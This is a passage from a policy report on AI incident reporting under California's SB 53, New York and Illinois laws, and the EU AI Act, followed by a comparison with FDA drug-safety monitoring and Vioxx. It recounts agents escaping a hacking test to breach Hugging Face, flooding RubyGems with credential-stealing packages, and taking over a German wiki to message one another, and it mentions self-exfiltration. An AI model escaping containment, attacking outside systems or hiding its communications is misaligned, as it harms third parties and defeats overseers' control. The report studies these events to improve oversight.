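The yearly report does not have to cover the summaries of internal risk, but OES could still use them to compare what a developer predicted with what later happened. Suppose a company rated the risk of agents escaping as low in its summary for April to June, and agents escaped in July. OES could then ask what the company had missed and examine its next summary more sceptically. If an incident fell below the threshold, OES would have to rely on whatever the company chose to publish about it.

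### Trust but verify

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. It starts from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until people may have been hurt.

One proposed approach is to write laws that produce evidence for later laws. Because developers have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. If the evidence shows that the practices are inadequate, legislators can tighten the rules with a better idea of what to require. SB 53 provides for part of this by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, taking account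 of technical developments and international standards.

So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected soon after the law passed that it contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That was a fair prediction of what happened in 2026. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI let them. Their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been.

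Singer and colleagues accept that the law is a first step. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for outside evaluators and provide a way to verify them, but companies still do not have to use an outside evaluator.

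They also treat how to sort incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Under SB 53's crude rule, OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. That is manageable while almost no incidents qualify for reporting. If legislators add losses of control to the reportable incidents, OES will need a way to decide quickly which reports signal a wider danger. Public reports will also matter more, since a victim may notice a breach first, as Hugging Face did, and OES could leave the earliest warning unread if reviewing these reports remains optional.

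The evidence dilemma only partly justifies the high threshold. A duty to report an escape costs a company far less than a ban on training would, and the state can repeal the duty if the reports prove useless. The case for waiting for more evidence is stronger for measures such as shutting down a model, where a mistake would be expensive.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three states require frontier developers to report certain incidents and require the largest to publish their safety frameworks, according to LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. The differences are mainly in speed and checking:

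- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a fifth of California's 15 days. It also created an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. In California, OES receives the reports and the attorney general enforces.
- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the most recent of the three, requires a yearly independent audit.

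Of these, Illinois's audit comes closest to providing the missing verification, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework before anything goes wrong. New York's shorter reporting deadline helps less than it appears to, because the longest delays in 2026 came before companies discovered their incidents.

LaRoche criticizes all three laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. California makes companies keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years but does not require them to keep logs of what an agent did. OES could therefore receive a prompt report about an incident that nobody can reconstruct.

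### Open models and agents outside the frontier

The three laws also focus on companies that train very large models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus misses much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this even more concerning than the Hugging Face breach.

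SB 53 would not require anyone to report a real worm of that kind if the model behind it fell below the computing threshold, though developers may voluntarily report incidents involving smaller models. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duty to report either, unless it is a frontier developer itself. The duty stays with the model's developer, which can report only what it discovers, and the developer of an open model usually cannot see what people do with it.

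Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, and would collect reports from everyone in the supply chain. This fits what British officials saw in the autumn, when attackers combined hacking tools with cheap open models. But many small firms would have to report, which California's legislators deliberately avoided, although they acknowledged that smaller developers might need their own law later. A narrower change would require whoever runs an agent to report when it causes serious damage, much as the federal order on automated driving covers operators as well as manufacturers. Criminals would still not report their own worms, so the state would also need reports from victims.

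### Industry's objections

Industry's main complaint is that the state, rather than the federal government, is making the rules. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI labs should only have to comply with federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some Californian bills might violate the constitutional rule against states unfairly restricting interstate trade. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53, though it too would have preferred federal rules.

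Fifty different reporting systems would waste effort, including that of staff who should be investigating the incident, but no federal system exists to replace them, and Wiener doubted that one would come. State officials have resisted attempts to override their laws. Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing one such proposal in Congress, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

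SB 53 also offers developers a way to avoid duplicate reporting. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates state law if it doesn't. One candidate is the FRONTIER bill in Congress. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill has a 72-hour deadline and four triggers for a report, three of which require no harm. Because guidance also qualifies, OES might be able to designate the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 if it found them strict enough. Those practices would then bind any company that opted in.

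Regulatory capture is also a concern. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura says large companies may be able to absorb such costs when competitors cannot. Senator Scott Wiener's office says instead that SB 53 keeps careful companies from losing out to less careful competitors, because it turns promises that leading developers had already made into legal duties.

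An incident report costs little, and SB 53 exempts smaller developers from the frameworks and quarterly summaries. The monitoring that OpenAI wants during training would be much more expensive, and a small developer with a frontier model could struggle to pay for it. But that developer's agents could also break into another company, as OpenAI's did, so exempting it from monitoring because of its revenue would be hard to justify for the most dangerous tests.

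## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires reports of a much wider range of harms than California's SB 53 does, including damage to health and violations of fundamental rights. It also divides monitoring by type of product. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Each member state's market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, oversee high-risk applications such as software that screens job applicants or calculates credit scores.

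The division is partly a result of timing. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article by Maarten Herbosch for the Institute for Law & AI, legislators first wrote rules for applications with a specific purpose and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They did not adapt the definition of a serious incident to models, which has caused much of the disagreement over how the Act applies to the Hugging Face breach.

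### What applies in December 2026

The rules for models are in force, but most of those for high-risk applications are not. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, and postponed them. The main dates are now:

- **2 August 2025:** The rules for general-purpose models began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had set out.
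- **2 December 2027:** The rules for stand-alone high-risk applications will apply. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses they cover.
- **2 August 2028:** The rules for high-risk AI inside other products, such as medical devices, will apply.

It is less clear whether companies must already report incidents involving high-risk applications. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. The duty to report is in Chapter IX, so it may formally apply already. But Chapter III also contains the rules that classify an application as high-risk, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the provisions defining the whole high-risk framework have been postponed. Companies can hardly report incidents involving high-risk applications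 before the law settles which applications are high-risk, so few such reports are likely before December 2027.

### What model developers send to the AI Office

The Act presumes a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive during training, which makes it similar to the advance notice of large training runs that the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested.

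Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. One of the two main documents that signatories give the AI Office is a framework, in which the company explains how it manages systemic risk in general and estimates when it will build a model that reaches a higher tier of risk. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

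The other document, a model report, covers a particular model's risks and safeguards, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It is due by release, which is late for upstream monitoring because the AI Office may first read about a model's risks on the day the public gets access to it. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version. The AI Office has a right to information, which AISI lacks, but it does not approve models in advance.

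Under the Code, companies also use evidence of harm to update their risk assessments. A company must revise its model report if something materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues list serious incidents and near misses as examples. These events can involve a similar model, so a company could have to reassess a released model after a similar unreleased one escapes. The weak point is that the company decides whether a near miss undermines its case, and it need only finish the revision within "a reasonable amount of time".

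Checking these documents takes expertise. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs said the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also thought the Office had no one whose job was to follow frontier developments and work out how they affected the Office's work. The chairs wrote the Code assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold, which would keep the number of reports manageable but might exclude smaller models with dangerous abilities.

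### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Companies that sell high-risk applications also have to monitor them after release. Under Article 72, they must collect and analyse data on how these applications perform throughout their life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the Commission describes these reports as an early warning system that should help authorities find harmful patterns.

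Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- **(a)** a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- **(b)** a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **(c)** a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- **(d)** serious harm to property or the environment.

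The Act sets deadlines for high-risk applications, but tells model developers only to report "without undue delay". The Code gives its signatories specific deadlines:

| Event | High-risk application (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate category |
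| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

For high-risk applications, the reporting period starts when the company, or in some cases the organisation using the product, becomes aware of the incident. For models, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A model developer can therefore know about a breach for weeks without missing the deadline if it has not yet connected the breach to its own agents.

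The Code partly compensates for this. Under it, developers should look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and tell users how to report problems. If a death like Adam Raine's happened in Europe, the developer would probably have to report it within ten days of learning that its chatbot was involved. The Code also explicitly includes serious harm to mental health. Standing harm would still be hard to report, since it has no single event from which to count the days.

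The first report can be short. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Code requires far more evidence than SB 53 does.

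### How information reaches someone who can act on it

Suppose a Spanish company sells recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model, and the software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have 15 days to report this to the Spanish authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out what happens next:

1. The company investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the problem. It must not alter the software in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authority.
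2. The authority informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.
3. It takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.
4. It notifies the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

The last step matters most if the fault lies in the underlying model. The Spanish authority would see one defective product, while the Commission might see similar reports from several countries about different products built on the same model. Article 75 also allows the Spanish authority to ask the AI Office for information it needs about the model but cannot get itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

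When the same company makes a model and the application built on it, the AI Office can supervise both in place of the national authorities, and the company would report incidents to the Office. The Omnibus significantly expanded the Office's supervisory powers, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). Having one supervisor reduces the risk that a model's developer and a product's maker will blame each other while two authorities each see only part of the evidence.

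A scientific panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, can also warn the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which could bring a dangerous model under the systemic-risk rules even if it used too little computing power to pass the threshold. The panel must include its reasons and the relevant facts. It does not have to wait for an incident, so published research or a worrying test result can prompt an alert and give the Office a reason to act.

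An alert does not oblige the Commission to do anything, but it can lead to the use of increasingly strong powers:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. The panel can ask it to do this if the panel needs the information for its own work.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts.
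3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

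The AI Office is therefore both tester and regulator, a combination that British MPs wanted to avoid for AISI. The advantage is that the Office can act on a bad evaluation result without first persuading another body.

### Under which duty did OpenAI report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Article 73 did not require this, because the agents were taking a hacking test and were not part of a high-risk application. The most plausible basis for the report is the duty in Article 55(1)(c) to report serious incidents, but applying it raises two difficulties.

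The breach may not have been a "serious incident" as the Act defines one. Of the four kinds of harm in the definition, LawAI finds that only serious harm to property could plausibly fit. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no serious incident to report.

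The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines on models include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". This arguably covers attacks by a model on someone else, as well as attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights. LawAI points out that the guidelines give "self-exfiltration" as an example, in which the model is the attacker and copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code supports this reading more strongly, because it requires a report if a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

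Neither document binds a court. LawAI defends the Commission's reading by arguing that EU courts interpret laws in light of their purpose and context, and that this duty exists so that regulators learn about systemic risks they could not otherwise see. That purpose would be hard to achieve if the duty excluded cyberattacks, one of the main systemic risks the Code requires developers to manage. A company facing a large fine could reply that legislators listed four kinds of harm and left out cyberattacks. The Commission's reading makes better policy sense, but it would be less open to challenge if legislators wrote it into the definition.

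The other difficulty is that the Act generally applies to models on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the internal model that did most of the damage. Küsters therefore concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty.

That conclusion gives too little weight to the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, notes that Sol is available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore has duties under the Act. LawAI argues that Sol's indirect involvement was enough to require a report, and that the report also had to cover the internal model because it would make little sense if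 it left out the main attacker.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. The exception probably helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act defines real-world testing as gathering data on how a system performs its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside one.

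OpenAI therefore probably had a duty to report under Article 55(1)(c), as the Commission interprets it. As a signatory to the Code, it had five days to report after learning that its models were involved. Investigators established this on 20 July, so the first report was due by 25 July, ten days before a report would have been due in California if SB 53 had applied. But the argument depends heavily on Sol. OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting if only the internal model had taken part, or if the agents had broken in a few days earlier.

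### The incidents with no clear report

OpenAI seems to have interpreted the duty narrowly in other cases. According to LawAI, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. Independent researchers revealed this in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

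Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirming that a report had arrived. He would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay".

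It is also unclear which duty would have applied to the wiki. No one has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so the incident does not easily fit any of the types for which the Code sets deadlines. A regulator monitoring risk would still want to know that agents had set up their own communication channel on someone else's website. The Act's definition starts with damage, so it suits a faulty product better than a model that escapes without causing harm, even though such an escape may be a warning.

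LawAI wants the AI Office to state clearly that developers must report attacks by their models, and near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. It also wants reporting to cover other systemic risks in the Code, including loss of control, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. The Office could make most of these changes by amending its guidelines. Requiring reports of incidents that involve only internal models would be harder to do this way, because it is uncertain whether the Act covers those models. Legislators may have to change the exemption for research and testing.

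### Enforcement since August

The Commission has used only the first of its powers so far, sending formal requests in late August to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

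OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' attacks, but the Office judged these insufficient and used its legal powers to send formal requests for more information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named both companies as recipients and said that several Chinese firms had also received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

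By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. The Code already gives a less readable chain of thought as an example of what a model report should cover, so either the Office had not received this information or it wanted more than the reports contained.

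Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would avoid the dispute over what counts as a "serious incident", because the duty to assess and reduce risk does not depend on a particular kind of harm. It would also mean using evidence of harm to enforce a duty that belongs mainly to upstream monitoring. The Commission would still have to overcome the exemption for research. It may also have to explain how it can penalise conduct from before 2 August 2026, when the duties already applied but its enforcement powers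 did not yet.

### What happens after a report

The EU's rules don't require anyone outside the company to investigate after a developer reports a serious incident, nor do they require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI identifies both as gaps. Under the Code, the company whose model was involved does the root cause analysis. The AI Office can order an evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out, but an evaluation is better suited to finding out what a model can do than why OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June. To find that out, the Office would have to request information from the company and depend on its answers.

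Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. A similar body for AI could examine an incident without first establishing whether the model was on the market. It could also publish findings for other developers to use. At present, another company with the same flaw in its test environment might learn of it only if OpenAI, Hugging Face or a journalist publishes the details.

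Article 78(5) of the Act allows EU authorities to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality arrangements. LawAI suggests that the United States could benefit from this. An American agency might learn about an American company's incident from EU authorities, provided that the company had reported it to them.

The AI Office also depends on companies to notice incidents. Outside researchers found the activity on both RubyGems and the German wiki, months after it began. Three civil society organisations and their co-signatories pointed out in a November open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations itself, including the figures for computing power and the evaluation results.

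## Drug safety before and after approval

The EU's AI Office combines jobs that British MPs would keep apart, and people in medicine have argued about a similar choice for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, and then watches for side effects in the people who take it. Both jobs belong to the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, but different offices do them. The Office of New Drugs reviews and approves drugs. Another office, called the Office of Drug Safety until 2006, studies the harm drugs do once they are on sale.

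### What trials and side-effect reports miss

A company tests a new drug on people in clinical trials, then sends the FDA an application of several thousand pages. Reviewers check the company's statistics, read individual reports of harm and compare how often patients fell ill with and without the drug. They approve the drug only if its demonstrated benefit outweighs its known risk for the people meant to take it. The FDA office that approves drugs spends about half its staff's effort on safety, according to *The Science of Safety* (2007), part of a study by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health.

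Trials still miss harms, mainly because companies design them to show that a drug works, which takes fewer patients than a test of safety would. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 users. A trial that gives it to 5,000 people has a 39% chance of producing at least one case, and reviewers could easily mistake a single case for a coincidence. Trials also tend to be short, and their carefully selected patients may be unlike the people who later take the drug for years alongside other medicines.

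After approving a drug, the FDA relied mostly on reports of suspected side effects. It received 422,889 in 2004, about 95% of them through manufacturers, and each safety evaluator had about 650 electronic reports a month to review. This system works well for detecting rare and unusual injuries. If a drug harms one in a million users and 10 million people take it each year, a research database that includes a few thousand of them will probably contain no cases, but doctors across the country will see about ten a year. Reports helped to show that the cholesterol drug cerivastatin destroyed muscle. FDA staff later calculated that routine statistical screening would have confirmed the problem within six months of approval.

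Reports are much less useful for detecting an increase in a common illness. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious reactions, according to an estimate in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

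### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review, because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. About 5,000 patients had taken it by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (2004), her Senate testimony defending the agency as deputy director of its Office of New Drugs.

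Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA had the results in June 2000. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx (roughly 20 people) had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen (roughly four).

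The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, because its patients needed pain relief. The difference in heart attacks between the Vioxx and naproxen groups could therefore mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck said naproxen had prevented them. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a 2004 analysis that pooled 18 trials and 11 other studies, estimated that it prevented about 14%. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), published in the same medical journal as the VIGOR article, reported that some of the article's data were inaccurate.

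In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the heart risk and advised against long-term use of the high dose, but this information was not in the "Warnings" section. David Graham, a scientist in the Office of Drug Safety, told senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Graham had meanwhile begun a study with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation that keeps its members' prescription and hospital records together. His team took 8,143 people who had suffered a serious heart attack or sudden cardiac death, matched them with similar people who had not, and compared the painkillers each group was taking. In the published version, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), high-dose Vioxx carried 3.6 times the risk of its main competitor,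 Celebrex. Few patients took the high dose, so the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 10 times.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 because of another trial, this one with a placebo group, which was testing whether the drug prevented colon polyps. Among its 2,600 patients, 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the discovery came "only by happenstance". Kweder credited the FDA's vigilance. Both have a point. Merck ran the trial to find a new use for the drug, but the FDA had insisted on careful monitoring of patients' hearts in all such trials.

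The evidence was available much earlier. The pooled analysis found that by the end of 2000, trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was more than twice as high for those taking Vioxx. Moslemzadeh and colleagues went back to British family doctors' records to see how soon the danger could have been detected. One of their methods compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months, so that lifelong differences between people cancelled out. It detected the risk within two years of the drug going on sale. But the researchers knew which drug and which illnesses to examine, whereas a regulator that screened every drug for every common illness would also get many false alarms.

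### How many people did it harm?

Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of almost fifty, partly because they cover different places and illnesses.

| Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 28,000 heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths in the US (Graham) | Risks from an early version of the Kaiser study, relative to Celebrex | Too low if Celebrex also raises the risk |
| 88,000 to 139,000 in the US (Graham) | Risks from Merck's own two trials | Assumes ordinary users faced the same risks as trial patients |
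| Potentially 1.3 million major cardiovascular events worldwide (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the polyp trial, times 80 million users | Assumes everyone took the drug for as long as the trial patients |

The middle estimate is the best known. Americans filled about 107 million prescriptions for Vioxx, 18% of them for the high dose. If each lasted 25 days, patients took the drug for about 7.3 million years in total. Among comparable people, between 8 and 12 in 1,000 have a heart attack each year. VIGOR suggested that the high dose multiplied that rate by five, and the polyp trial suggested that the standard dose doubled it. At the lower rate of 8 in 1,000, this gives about 41,000 extra cases from the high dose and 47,000 from the standard dose, or 88,000 altogether. Graham thought 30–40% of the victims had probably died.

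No one can identify most of these people, because each heart attack might have happened anyway. The total can only be estimated by comparing heart attack rates with and without the drug. People harmed by chatbots are likely to be hard to identify for the same reason.

### Should the office that approves a drug also judge its safety?

Graham argued that the FDA had a conflict of interest because the Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided whether to act against them afterward. He said his own office had no power and had to persuade the officials who had approved a drug that they had a problem. He also said managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx and threatened to stop him from presenting them. Kweder replied that colleagues had questioned his methods and that he had revised his conclusions voluntarily.

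He also objected to the standard of proof. Before approval, a company has to show with 95% confidence that its drug works, which protects patients from useless drugs. After approval, Graham said, the office demanded the same confidence that a drug was dangerous, which can keep a dangerous drug on the market. His own study narrowly missed that threshold. It estimated that the standard dose raised the risk by 47%, but the plausible range ran from a 1% reduction to more than a doubling. A regulator could conclude either that the danger was unproven or that the drug probably endangered millions of people.

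Graham's evidence only partly supports the case for a separate safety body. According to him, a senior manager in the safety office itself called the Vioxx study "a scientific rumor" eight days before the drug's withdrawal. He thought such managers saw their job as pleasing the approvers, but a new agency could have timid managers too. He also cited Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure and stayed on sale in the US for more than two years after its withdrawal in Britain. But Britain's regulator also handled both approval and monitoring, so the US delay must have had other causes too.

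Kweder told the Senate hearing that an independent safety office was "an idea worth looking carefully at", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004). Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd backed a bill to create such an office. Michael Enzi and Edward Kennedy instead proposed requiring a risk-management plan for every new drug, Formulary Watch reported.

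### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to examine the system, and the institute released its report in September 2006. The report's chapter on the agency's organisation, *A Culture of Safety* (2007), confirmed much of what Graham had described. Questions from the safety office to the approving office often went into a "black hole". The safety office had changed leadership eight times and been reorganised four times in ten years. In a 2003 survey of the centre's reviewers, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations.

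Funding made the imbalance worse. Fees from drug companies paid for about half of the centre's work and came with targets for speed, such as completing 90% of priority reviews within six months, but no equivalent targets for safety. In 2006 the FDA had $1.6 million for outside studies of drug safety in large medical databases, too little to complete one high-priority study of drugs for attention deficit disorder. The government's programme for vaccines received $13 million in 2004.

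Even so, the Institute of Medicine advised against a separate centre. Its main reason was that a drug's risks make sense only next to its benefits. A body that saw only injuries might restrict a drug that saves more people than it harms, and approvers already complained that safety staff were too cautious for this reason. Separation would also waste the knowledge that reviewers build up over years of following a drug through its trials. The committee recommended keeping both offices and making them more equal:

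- a member of the safety office would join the review team for every new drug;
- the two offices would have joint authority over safety measures after approval;
- Congress would set targets for safety as well as speed;
- the head of the FDA would serve a six-year term, to reduce turnover and political pressure.

Under joint authority, two offices with equal power can disagree indefinitely while people keep taking the drug, so someone above them still has to decide. The committee accepted that its plan might fail, and that Congress might then have no alternative to major structural change.

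### The 2007 law and Sentinel

Congress kept the two functions in one agency. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 gave the FDA new powers over drug safety and allowed more funding for it, according to HHS, the federal health department. The agency could now order a company to study a drug already on sale, change its label or follow a plan to control its risks. Previously, it had to negotiate label wording while sales continued. *Drug Safety* (2009), a report from the GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had begun to improve its monitoring but had more to do.

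The law also required the FDA to build a system that could search the medical data of 100 million people. In this system, called Sentinel, insurers and health organisations keep their own records. They convert their data to a common format, run the same FDA program on it, and return totals instead of individual patients' files. The FDA can then see how many people took a drug as well as how many fell ill, so it can calculate the rate of illness, which it can't do from side-effect reports alone.

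Monitoring after approval can correct false alarms as well as reveal hidden harm. After the blood thinner Pradaxa went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency checked the pilot version of its Sentinel monitoring system and found that new users of Pradaxa bled no more often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors may have been more likely to report problems with an unfamiliar drug.

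Graham's study of Vioxx took nearly three years. Sentinel would probably have shortened the investigation because much of the data would have been ready. But Sentinel still depends on someone asking the right question, and insurance records often omit smoking and over-the-counter medicines.

### Aviation's independent investigators

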